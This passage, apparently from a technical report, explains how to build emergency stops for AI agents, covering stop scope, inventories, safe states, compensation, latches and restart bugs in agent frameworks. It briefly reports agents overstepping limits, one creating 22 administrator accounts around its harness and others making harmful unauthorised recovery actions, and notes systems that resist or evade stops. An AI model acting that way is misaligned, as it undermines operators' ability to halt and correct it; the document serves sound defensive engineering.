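- On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which was still handling a small amount of traffic.

The last known copy kept running for nine days after the first measures. OpenAI reports no harm from it, and staff may have overlooked it because its traffic was low. The models were OpenAI's own and ran on systems it controlled, yet the company still had to find out what the stop should cover while carrying it out. A less careful company might have considered the job finished on 23 July.

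### When a stop can't be narrow enough

When the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's stop covered far more people than the order required. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

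The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after the withdrawal.

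A stop can be selective only by distinctions that the system already records. Anthropic could switch off two models and leave the others running because its systems already distinguished between models. They did not reliably distinguish between nationalities, and the company couldn't add that distinction in an evening. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order, but it would have faced the same technical difficulty with an order it agreed with.

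The retailer could face a similar choice. Suppose a tax error affects only orders from Belgium, which account for 5 percent of refunds. If every payment instruction includes the customer's country, the gate can block the 10 Belgian refunds a minute and let the other 190 through. If the country is missing, the retailer has to stop all 200, which over an hour would hold back 600 wrong refunds and 11,400 correct ones.

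The retailer should record the country, since this takes little effort, but the emergency stop should still block all refunds. An operator who had to choose from a list of countries would need to diagnose the fault first, and might diagnose it wrongly. Staff can narrow the block to the affected countries once they understand the problem, and most of the delayed customers will have waited only an extra hour.

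### Keeping an inventory

The retailer needs a list of everything that each button covers, how the stop reaches it and how long it can still act after somebody presses the button. For "Stop all refunds", the list might look like this:

| Part | How the stop reaches it | Longest time it can still act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, the sub-agent and the nightly job | The gate refuses their payments | 2 seconds |
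| Complaints in the queue | The queue stops handing out messages | 2 seconds |
| Refunds waiting at the bank | The stop function sends cancellations | 10 minutes, if a cancellation fails |
| The warehouse's signed token | The issuer refuses to renew it | 60 minutes |

The stop latency of the whole button is the longest time in the last column. Here it is 60 minutes, so halving the gate's delay would prevent a few refunds but leave the latency unchanged. The retailer would gain much more by sending the warehouse's refunds through the gate, or by giving the warehouse a token that the bank checks on every request.

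A list that an engineer writes once will soon be out of date, because an agent can create new sub-agents, jobs and tokens within seconds. The harness should therefore add an entry whenever the agent creates or delegates work, before that work begins. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the list will contain a harmless entry for something that doesn't exist, whereas a crash in the reverse order could leave a sub-agent running without an entry.

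Before going through the list, the stop function also has to prevent new work from starting. Otherwise a sub-agent near the bottom could start another while the function was still stopping the workers at the top.

Delegation makes the list harder to keep complete. If the warehouse passes its token to a courier, the retailer's harness cannot record the transfer. The retailer can forbid this in the contract, but it is safer to tie the token to the warehouse's own systems so that nobody else can use it.

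An agent that works around its harness also won't register what it creates. The 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI are an example. The retailer should therefore regularly compare its inventory with records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of active keys and the cloud company's list of running machines, and investigate anything missing from the inventory. If the issuer also renews tokens only for parts in the inventory, an unregistered program loses its access when its current token expires, even if nobody has noticed it.

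## The safe state, and undoing what was done

Once the stop has reached everything on the retailer's inventory, the agent can cause no more side effects, but its unfinished work remains. That work has to be put in a safe state, which is a condition that people can leave unattended without the hazard continuing or growing. The definition doesn't mention power because switching off makes some systems safe and others more dangerous.

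### When "off" is safe

A metal press is dangerous because it moves, so it is usually safe once it has stopped and its power is off. A magnetic chuck has to keep gripping the workpiece, so its safe state is to stay on.

To shut down safely, a chemical plant has to pass through several conditions in the right order. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore work out the sequence in advance, and trained operators follow it from written procedures. In the United States, a federal court that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger has to let the operator shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

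The safe state can also depend on how far a process has got. If a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train at a platform, the alarm applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform because passengers can leave more safely there.

A software agent that issues refunds can simply stop if it hasn't sent the payment instruction. If it has, the retailer first needs a record that the money may have gone out.

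Systems outside an agent can also depend on it. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes days to return. The safe state for such an agent has to include the water supply, so its designers need a fallback for the plants as well as a way to stop the agent.

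### When the preset safe state is wrong

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid hitting her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator, describes the accident as the most severe in the company's history.

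According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software's safety response to a collision depended on details such as the place of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases it pulled the car over, out of traffic, and in others it kept the car where it was. In this case the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the corrected version would have kept the car stationary.

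*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from the investigation reports. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then began to move again about a twentieth of a second later and reached 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise's remote staff connected after the manoeuvre had begun. The car stopped for good after 8.8 seconds because its software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The engineering firm that examined the crash found no hardware or software failure, so the car behaved as designed.

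The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. In his view, the car should at least have waited for the remote staff's approval before moving again.

A stop button with a preset safe state can fail in the same way, although nobody pressed a button in this case. The preset was reasonable, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block a fire engine. It failed because it relied on the car to diagnose a collision within a fraction of a second, with a poor view of what had happened. Stopping was right whatever the diagnosis, but moving again was right only if nobody was under the car. Any action after the halt should therefore require better evidence than the halt itself.

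For the refund agent, the equivalent of pulling over would be a stop that automatically claims back every recent refund. If the operator stopped the agent because of a few wrong refunds among many correct ones, most of the customers who lost their money would have been entitled to keep it.

### Pressing without weighing the consequences

ISO requires an emergency stop to bring a machine to its safe state without creating new hazards, needing further intervention or making the person who presses it weigh the consequences. ISO also accepts that halting may not be enough. Depending on the machine, the stop can trigger other functions that reduce the harm, such as reversing a movement, but the standard doesn't cover how to design them.

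The requirement that a safe state need no further intervention applies only to the hazard. Someone still has to free a jammed workpiece after the machine stops. Similarly, a software stop may leave a list of doubtful payments for staff to check in the morning, as long as the problems don't get worse overnight.

Agents make it hard for an operator to press the stop button without first weighing the consequences. Suppose an operator notices that refunds look unusually frequent. The cause could be a faulty policy or the usual rise after a holiday. If stopping the agent would leave hundreds of customers with half-finished refunds and take two colleagues the rest of the week to sort out, the operator will want to check the cause first.

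That hesitation can be quite rational. Let *p* be the probability that the refunds are wrong, and let *C* be the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless. Checking takes five minutes, in which the agent issues 1,000 more refunds worth 40,000 euros. Pressing at once is cheaper on average if

*p* × 40,000 > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + 40,000).

If a needless stop costs 10,000 euros, the operator should press the button only when the probability that a stop is needed is above 20 percent. If it costs 400 euros, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, so almost any real suspicion is enough. This calculation leaves out blame, which probably makes people wait longer, since everyone will know who pressed the button but might not know who edited the policy.

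An operator shouldn't be doing this calculation in an emergency. Under ISO's rule it is the designer's job, and the designer does it by making *C* so small that pressing stop is always the right choice. Most of that reduction comes from the safe state. If every refund is either complete or on a list that staff can clear in half an hour, a company can tolerate a false alarm every month.

Machines don't always meet the demand either. An escalator's emergency stop halts the steps at once and can throw riders off balance, while an ordinary stop slows them gently. When a stop is dangerous, the people responsible for it have a reason to discourage its use. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure people. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing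 and strangled the rider.

### A safe state for software

A program has no posture that an operator can look at, as one can look at a raised robot arm. The retailer therefore has to define the safe state by conditions that must all hold at the same time. For the refund agent, these could be:

- Nothing in the stop's span of control can cause another refund or email.
- No stopped process still holds a lock on a customer's account or on the ledger.
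- Every payment that has gone through, or may have, has a matching entry in the ledger.
- Every action with an unknown outcome is on a list, together with its idempotency key and the time the harness sent it.
- No deadline outside the agent will make things worse before somebody is due to look.

The last condition is the easiest to forget. If the bank holds refunds for ten minutes before paying them, an agent that has stopped completely is still not in a safe state, because the pending refunds will go through anyway. The same is true if the agent has rented a server that is still adding to the bill.

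None of the conditions requires the agent's work to be finished, or even correct. A mistaken refund of 40 euros is a loss, but the loss will be no larger tomorrow. The money may become harder to recover if the customer spends it, so the safe state can't be left unattended indefinitely. The retailer should state how long its safe state lasts, for instance until the next working morning.

A program can test most of these conditions with ordinary queries. For example, it can list the open locks in the database and compare the ledger with the bank's list of payments. The dashboard should show separately whether the agent has stopped and whether the conditions hold, and it should identify any condition that fails. If it showed only a green "stopped" light, the operator might go home while a lock was still blocking 50 customers' accounts.

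### A batch of 1,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer gives the agent a batch of 1,000 refunds of 40 euros each, and an operator presses the stop partway through. By then, 600 refunds are done, 380 haven't started, and 20 have an unknown outcome because the agent has sent the instruction but not yet received a reply.

| Refunds | Number | Money paid out | Entry in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 600 | 24,000 euros | Paid |
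| Unknown | 20 | Between 0 and 800 euros | Unknown, with key and time |
| Not started | 380 | 0 euros | Not started, and blocked |

The right-hand column contains everything the retailer needs. Without it, staff have only the number 1,000 and some memory of how far the agent had got. If they run the whole batch again without idempotency keys, 600 customers receive a second refund, which costs 24,000 euros. If they treat the 20 unknown refunds as not started, they may pay up to 800 euros twice. If they treat them as done, up to 20 customers may never get their money, and the retailer will learn of it through complaints.

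The stop must block the 380 queued items, because if they are just left in the queue, the batch will continue as soon as anyone starts a worker.

A clean-up program can usually resolve the 20 listed cases soon. With the delays assumed earlier, it can resolve each one by checking the bank's records 65 seconds after the harness sent the instruction. If the records show 12 of the payments, the final count is 612 refunds paid and 388 unpaid, and the retailer has spent 24,480 euros. If the bank's system is down for the night, all 20 cases stay on the list. Some customers then wait longer for their money, but the retailer pays out nothing in the meantime.

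This state works equally well whether the batch was right or wrong. If the operator pressed the button by mistake, staff can later release the 388 unpaid refunds. If the batch was fraudulent, they can use the same ledger to identify the 612 payments to pursue. The stop function therefore doesn't require the operator to give a reason.

### Sagas

Pursuing those payments is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The standard method comes from databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that last so long that they hold up shorter ones waiting for the same data.

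Their solution was to split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, between which other work can run. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. Each step therefore needs a compensating partner. Write *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ for the steps of a refund and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ for their partners:

1. *T*₁ enters a refund of 40 euros in the ledger. *C*₁ adds an opposite entry, so the two cancel out.
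2. *T*₂ pays the customer through the bank. *C*₂ asks the customer to send the money back.
3. *T*₃ emails the customer about the refund. *C*₃ sends a correction.

A successful refund runs as *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃. If the email fails permanently and the retailer wants to undo the refund, the sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The compensations run in reverse because later steps depend on earlier ones. If *C*₁ ran first and the program crashed before *C*₂, the ledger would show no refund while the customer still had the 40 euros. In reverse order, a crash between *C*₂ and *C*₁ leaves a ledger entry for money that has already come back. This is also an error, but the retailer has lost nothing and will find the entry when it compares its books with the bank's.

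A saga does not return everything to how it was, because other people can see the result of each step as soon as that step commits. The customer may spend the 40 euros before *C*₂ begins, and a manager may already have counted the refund in a weekly report. The guarantee also assumes that the compensations work. If the customer refuses to return the money, running *C*₁ would make the ledger wrong. The program should then keep the original entry and record that the customer owes 40 euros.

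Finishing an interrupted task often takes less work than undoing it. If a refund was correct and only its email is missing, finishing takes one message, while undoing takes two actions, one of which depends on the customer's goodwill. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing whether the refund was correct. In the ordinary use of a saga, a step fails and the program detects the failure. When an operator presses the stop because of a bad returns policy, every step has succeeded, and nothing in the log distinguishes a wrong refund from a correct one.

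### Which effects can be undone

Research on automated planning defines an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, according to *POLAR* (2026), a study of risk prevention for agents. Many of an agent's effects don't meet that definition but can still be partly repaired, so a stop function has to distinguish these from effects that are fully reversible and effects that can't be repaired at all.

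| Class | What the retailer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Removing a temporary hold from a customer's account |
| Compensable | Offset the effect, with some trace or cost remaining | Claiming back a refund |
| Irreversible | Nothing that offsets the effect | An email that shows one customer another's bank details |

The class depends on the particular effect, not on the tool that caused it. An email that promises a refund too early is compensable, because a correction and an apology mostly put it right. An email that discloses someone's bank details is irreversible, even if the same tool sent it, so labelling the whole tool "compensable" would misclassify the second email.

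Effects can also change class over time. While the bank holds a refund for ten minutes, the refund is practically reversible, since cancelling it leaves the money where it was. Once the bank pays it, the refund is compensable. If the customer then closes the account and moves abroad, the retailer may have to write the money off. Similarly, some systems keep deleted files for 30 days, during which a deletion can be reversed. An emergency stop is more useful the longer effects stay reversible, and the retailer can often extend that time by negotiating a holding period or turning on a recycle bin.

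Khan uses the same distinction to limit a gate's role mainly to protecting against irreversible effects and those already committed elsewhere. Compensable effects can also be repaired afterwards, but Khan's gate doesn't provide that repair, so a company needs both a gate and a way to make repairs.

### Adding rollback to agents

Most agents have no rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

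The most obvious mechanism is a snapshot, in which the harness saves the agent's memory at intervals and restores an earlier version when something goes wrong. Restoring the memory does not reverse transactions at the bank. If the retailer returns a worker to its state before it refunded order 5512, the worker has no record of the refund and may issue it again. The restored memory may also contain an authorisation that the agent had already used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that deal with these problems, for example by logging irreversible effects separately or by recording a compensating action for each remote change. None of them removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached an outside service.

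#### A recovery manager outside the model

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the saga idea to agents that decide their next step as they go. Nobody can write the compensation sequence in advance without knowing which steps the agent will take, so RAC builds it from a log.

Before the harness executes a tool call, RAC records the call as pending in a persistent log, then marks it as completed or failed afterwards. When a call fails, a recovery manager retries it, unless the failure looks permanent, and then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, the recovery manager begins a rollback. It uses the log to work out which steps depended on which, then runs the compensating action for each step, undoing dependent steps before the steps they depended on. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number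 from the reply to the original booking.

The developer or the tool's description can specify which action cancels which. If neither does, the manager queries a language model. Perera and colleagues used the language model in most of their tests, so the results show how the system performs with little preparation by developers.

They compared RAC with an ordinary agent, with the same agent told to recover from failures, and with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three rows of the table come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the last row's task, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the other two.

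| Test | Ordinary agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail tasks | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom tasks | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Group booking | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

In the customer-service tasks, an agent also succeeds if it hands the customer to a human and leaves no side effects. This matters for the telecom results, where RAC completed 99 percent of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2 percent. Handing customers to a human is a poor way to run a telecom service, but it is close to what an emergency stop should achieve.

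The group booking test is the closest the study comes to undoing an agent's work, but it provides little evidence. Each system had only three runs. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with the more advanced GPT-5.4, all four systems, including RAC, failed every run. They attribute such declines to hallucinations by the model. They also wrote this test themselves and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the comparison of RAC with SagaLLM is weaker than the comparison of RAC with an ordinary agent.

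In another test, SagaLLM had to schedule jobs on machines that had broken down permanently. Without a budget limit, it went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. On real accounts, each compensation would have been a new side effect.

RAC would need changes before it could handle clean-up in an emergency stop. It would have to skip the retries and alternatives, since an operator who has just pressed the button doesn't want a failed refund repeated. It would also need a rule for calls that were still pending, because the published rollback procedure works from completed calls. In the batch of 1,000, the pending calls are the 20 refunds with an unknown outcome.

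The remaining change is to how RAC treats tools without a known compensation. It assumes they have no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplification. A stop function should assume the opposite, because an irreversible action such as sending an email has no compensation either, and RAC would treat it as harmless. The stop function should put every action without a known compensation on the list for staff.

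#### Holding effects back

Chen, Dong and Liu (2026), in *Cordon*, try to avoid the need for compensation by treating a whole task as one transaction. The agent works on local copies that the system can discard, and its external effects wait in a staging area. Cordon checks the complete sequence of steps before it releases any effects.

An emergency stop before the release leaves very little to undo, because the staged effects and local copies can be discarded. The drawback of staging is that some tasks need a real reply halfway through. For example, an agent can't choose a hotel to match a flight until the airline has confirmed the flight. Staging would work well for the refund agent, because its three steps are always the same and customers can wait a few minutes. After the release, however, the payments are at the bank and the retailer must rely on compensation again.

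### Halting first, repairing later

Halting an agent takes away its authority, but every clean-up action needs authority, often more than the original task did. For example, an agent that can both issue refunds and take money back from customers is more dangerous than one that can only issue refunds.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured what happens when agents repair their own work, which would be convenient because they already have the context. The study used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated environment in which agents write short programs to operate apps such as an online shop. Sometimes a program crashes after some of its changes have taken effect. The agent then receives an error message, rewrites the program and carries on.

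Trofimov and Novikov replayed a random sample of 200 such cases, comparing the apps' databases before the crash, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed in 145 cases that the crashed program had left changes behind, and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did something harmful that the task didn't allow. Weighted to represent all the recorded cases, the rate is 24.6 percent, with a plausible range from about 16 to 34 percent.

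Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect, such as a purchase. In three of the others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began, and in some it ordered the wrong product. None of the 30 agents repaired the damage by the end of the run. A pilot in which the model labelled its own operations brought no detectable improvement, because the model gave new labels to repeats of the same operation.

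The figure is better evidence of the general risk than of how current models perform. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and the small open model gpt-oss-20b account for most of the sample, nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the crash caused every error. Newer models may recover far better. But these agents were trying to finish an ordinary task and had no reason to do harm. After an emergency stop, the retailer has a specific reason to distrust the agent, and even a failure rate well below a quarter would be too high.

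A separate, fixed program is better here for the same reasons as in a controlled wind-down, and engineers can also test it thoroughly. A refund with three steps can be interrupted at only seven points. One is before it starts, and each step adds two more, one where its outcome is unknown and one where it is complete. In general, *n* steps in a row give 2*n* + 1 points. The engineers can stop a test refund at each one and check whether the program reaches the safe state. When an agent makes up its own sequence of steps, the engineers have no such list to test, and the program can do little more than record what happened and call a person.

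A language model without credentials can still help with the repair. It can read the log, group the doubtful refunds and draft a plan, because its text has no effect until a person acts on it.

#### Which repairs should be automatic

The stop itself should make only repairs that are right whatever caused the emergency, or that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong. Releasing a dead worker's lock and marking a refund as unknown meet this test. So does cancelling a payment that the bank is still holding, since a customer with a genuine claim loses only some time. Claiming money back from customers doesn't. If 30 of the 612 paid refunds were wrong, automatically claiming them all back would also affect the 582 customers who were entitled to theirs, some of whom may already have spent the money.

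An hour's delay might turn a few recoverable refunds into losses, because customers also spend money that isn't theirs. For amounts like 40 euros, it seems reasonable to accept that risk to avoid taking money from the wrong people. A company whose agent had transferred 4 million euros to a fraudster would reasonably have its bank request a recall within seconds.

Published designs disagree about whether compensating for an agent's action needs separate authorisation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that permits an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition later turns out to be false. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, doesn't compensate automatically and treats any compensation as a protected operation that needs its own authorisation.

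A repair is faster when permission for it comes with the original action, because nobody has to find a manager in the middle of the night. But a person who gave permission to pay a customer may never have considered whether to allow a debit as well. The retailer can use both arrangements, granting advance permission for repairs that pass the test above and requiring separate approval for the rest.

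The five-plane architecture notes that when several agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If the sub-agent for disputed orders has seen a refund in the ledger and closed the customer's complaint, claiming the refund back also means reopening the complaint. The refund worker's log alone doesn't show this, so the clean-up program should search all agents' logs for the same order number before anyone approves the claim.

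### The safe state in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act will require the stop button of a high-risk AI system, or its equivalent, to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state.

Perez finds that, apart from the safe state and who may trigger the stop, provisions for stopping a system seldom specify when to stop it, how to deal with a system that resists or evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. None of the seven instruments in the survey that have binding stopping requirements fully specifies what an operator must preserve during an interruption.

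Some vagueness is unavoidable, because the same article has to cover both a medical device and a program that ranks job applicants. For the medical device, "off" may be the most dangerous state. For the ranking program, a safe state might mean that no rejections go out after the stop and that every applicant with an open case is listed. A company can write down such conditions for its own system, test whether the system meets them and show the results to a regulator, which would give "safe state" a definite meaning at least for that system. Technical standards could later define it for whole groups of systems.

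The requirement does not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the sectoral laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably in neither group, so the retailer will have to define the agent's safe state even though the law doesn't require it.

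## Reset and restart

Once the refund agent is in a safe state, it has to stay there until a person decides that it may work again. The latch is the part of a stop that ensures this. On most machines the latch is mechanical, so the button stays down after someone presses it, even if the power fails, until somebody pulls or twists it out. ISO (2006) introduced the requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching in the second edition of its emergency stop standard. The current standard for the buttons, IEC (2026), does not apply to devices without a mechanical latch.

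ISO now has four rules for what happens after the press, each of which prevents a different accident.

- The stop holds until someone resets it by hand. Otherwise a metal press could start moving again as soon as the operator let go of the button to help a colleague whose sleeve was caught.
- Until then, no start command has any effect on the stopped operations. Somebody at another control panel might send one without knowing about the emergency.
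- Only an intentional human action can reset the stop. A timer could run out while a person was still inside the machine.
- The reset does not start the machine. The person at the button may not be able to see everyone nearby, so starting takes a separate command.

A designer can break the last rule with a single setting. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* explains that the company's safety software offers a choice between an automatic restart and a "restart inhibit" after somebody releases the button. If the designer chooses automatic restart, something else in the control system has to keep the machine from starting.

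### Reset, restart and resumption

A reset only releases the latch. The agent can then restart from the beginning or resume its earlier work. To restart the agent, the harness runs the model with an empty memory and its current instructions. To resume the work, the harness loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's conversation, plan and progress, and continues from there.

In the batch of 1,000 refunds, restarting the agent with no record of its earlier work would repeat all 600 completed payments. Resuming from a checkpoint that included 580 of them would repeat only 20, but it would also restore the agent's whole memory, including the wrong returns policy. Resuming is therefore a good choice after a power cut, when the agent was doing the right thing. After an emergency stop, it is usually safer to discard the agent's memory and take the list of completed refunds from the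 ledger and the bank.

In software, a reset can also start the agent by accident. Suppose the gate has blocked all payments since four o'clock, but the 20 workers are still running and retry them every ten seconds. If somebody opens the gate at six, refunds go out within ten seconds, although nobody has given a start command. To prevent this, the stop has to end the workers and set their unfinished work aside until a person releases it.

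### Software that restarts what has stopped

Engineers often design software to recover from failures without human help, which makes it harder to keep a stop latched. A process supervisor, such as the part of Kubernetes that keeps a set number of workers running, starts a replacement whenever a worker stops, whether it crashed or an operator killed it.

Some vendors promise recovery as a feature. DBOS's *Concurrent Executions*, the documentation of a system for running long tasks, says the system guarantees that every task runs to completion. If one server crashes or becomes unreachable, another takes over its unfinished tasks. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution*, a post by a competing vendor, likewise calls for a system that "guarantees the code runs to completion no matter what". The retailer wants this on an ordinary day, but in an emergency it means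 that killing a server moves the agent's work to another one.

A scheduler is simpler. It starts jobs such as the retailer's nightly retry at fixed times, whatever happened earlier in the day.

#### One refund message after a kill

Queues cause a less obvious problem because they can hand out the same job twice. The retailer might keep customers' complaints in Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), which gives each message to one worker and hides it from the others for a set period. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, this period is 30 seconds by default, and receiving a message doesn't delete it. The worker has to delete the message after finishing the job, or it becomes visible again and another worker can take it.

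Suppose each of a refund's three steps again takes 2 seconds, and the worker deletes the message at the end. The following could then happen to the message about order 5512.

1. At 16:00:00, a worker takes the message, and the queue hides it until 16:00:30.
2. At 16:00:04, the bank pays the customer 40 euros.
3. At 16:00:05, an operator kills all 20 workers. This one has not yet sent the email or deleted the message.
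4. By 16:00:10, the supervisor has started 20 new workers, which carry on with the other complaints in the queue.
5. At 16:00:30, the message becomes visible again and a new worker takes it.
6. At 16:00:34, the bank pays the customer another 40 euros.

Every component has worked as designed. All 20 killed workers had taken their messages in the 6 seconds before the kill, so all 20 messages return to the queue 24 to 30 seconds after it. With the workers spread evenly over the three steps, about 6 had already paid the customer and another 7 were doing so. Processing the messages again leads to 20 payments after the stop, 6 to 13 of them duplicates. Idempotency keys would let the bank ignore the duplicates, but the other 7 to 14 customers would still receive their first wrong refund.

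A longer hiding period only delays the problem. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a 10-second job in a queue with a 15-minute timeout, where a failed attempt leads to a long wait before the next. With that setting, an engineer who looked for waiting messages at 16:10 would have to count the hidden ones too, or be surprised by 20 refunds five minutes later. AWS's *Setting Visibility Timeout in Amazon SQS* warns that a standard queue may deliver a message twice even during the timeout.

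### Where to store the latch and what must check it

The latch must outlast everything the stop kills. If it is a variable in a worker's memory, it disappears with the worker, and the replacement starts without it. A file on the worker's server survives the kill but has no effect on another server that takes over the task. Pausing the queue stops only work that comes through the queue, so a nightly job that bypasses it will still run.

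The retailer therefore needs to store the latch in a durable database that all these programs can read, on a machine outside the stop's span of control. Only the stop and reset functions should be able to change it. The latch must not expire, because expiry would reset the stop without human action.

Machine builders make a similar choice. ISO (2017), the standard on unexpected start-up, distinguishes between a stop command that the stop device maintains and one that the machine's control system maintains. Software has no physical button that stays down, so the database has to maintain the stop command.

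It isn't enough for each worker to check the latch when it starts. *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a post on the forum for the agent framework LangGraph, describes a test in which one worker froze while waiting for a model's response. A second worker took over the task and finished it, then the first resumed and wrote its own results too. A refund worker could similarly check the latch at 16:00, freeze, and send a payment at 16:20 without checking again.

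The system should check the latch at the last point before a side effect. The gate has to read it before releasing each payment, and the credential service has to read it before renewing a credential. If either can't reach the database, it should refuse. The supervisor, queue and scheduler should also check the latch to avoid starting workers that can't do anything, but a mistake there would not let a payment through.

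A worker that stays frozen until after the reset could pass through the reopened gate. To prevent this, the stop can increase a number stored with the latch, and the gate can reject any request that carries an older number. A worker that started under number 8 then stays blocked when the agent restarts under number 9. Khan compares SoundGate's block on cancelled runs to the "fencing tokens" that distributed systems use for this purpose.

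### Which frameworks repeat completed actions

Even with a good latch, the agent may repeat earlier actions when it resumes. In the study of six frameworks, Khan tested this with a step that performed an action and then asked for approval. After a person approved, LangGraph and its JavaScript version performed the action again. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK did not repeat it. CrewAI has no approval of this kind, so it has no result.

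The difference comes from what each framework saves. LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its start, including anything the step did before the pause, as its documentation mentions. The other three keep the results of completed work and continue from there. In the 1,000 random workflows that Khan ran in LangGraph, the step containing the approval always ran again, but completed actions in other steps happened only once. A developer can therefore avoid this duplicate by putting the payment and the approval request in separate steps.

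Saving finished results doesn't help with a step that is cut off midway, which will often happen when a stop kills processes. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* states that completed steps do not run again, but an interrupted step starts again from the top, so its side effects "need to be safe to repeat".

#### After a crash

A later study, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), tested what happens when a process dies and another continues its work, again using plain functions and a separate log of side effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated a completed task even though it had already saved the result. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, describes these saved results as part of the framework's protection against failures. Khan also killed a two-task workflow after each of its five save operations. Completed work ran again in all four cases where the workflow was unfinished.

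CrewAI's documentation says that it resumes "without re-running completed work", but in the test it ran a completed step twice. CrewAI had rebuilt its own state from the beginning, so its final count was correct and the duplicate appeared only in the outside log. A retailer who checked only the agent's state after a restart would miss the second payment, which is another reason to compare the ledger with the bank's records.

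By contrast, pydantic-graph, another framework, failed to load its own saved file after a crash in the middle of a step. This is a defect in ordinary use, but it means that nothing is repeated and a person decides what to do next.

Khan has also reported a bug to LangGraph's developers in "sync" mode, in which, according to LangChain, the framework saves every checkpoint before it continues. LangGraph saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint separately, without ensuring that the results are saved first. After a crash between the two saves, the same task ran again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate side effect, and there are three proposed fixes. In the later study, Khan deliberately created both save orders, and LangGraph 1.2.9 recovered in the same way from each. The outcome is therefore more predictable in that version, but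 completed work can still run again after a crash.

#### One approval, several payments

Two other results in Khan's later study matter to anyone who resumes an agent by hand. The first concerns several processes resuming the same paused run at once, for instance when two colleagues click "resume" on different servers. When 16 processes did this in LangGraph, a single approval led to 16 side effects in each of ten repetitions. For the retailer, that would be 640 euros instead of 40. The approval stays available while the approved step runs, so slow steps are the most exposed. With Khan's fix, each process had to claim the approval in a shared database first, and only one could continue.

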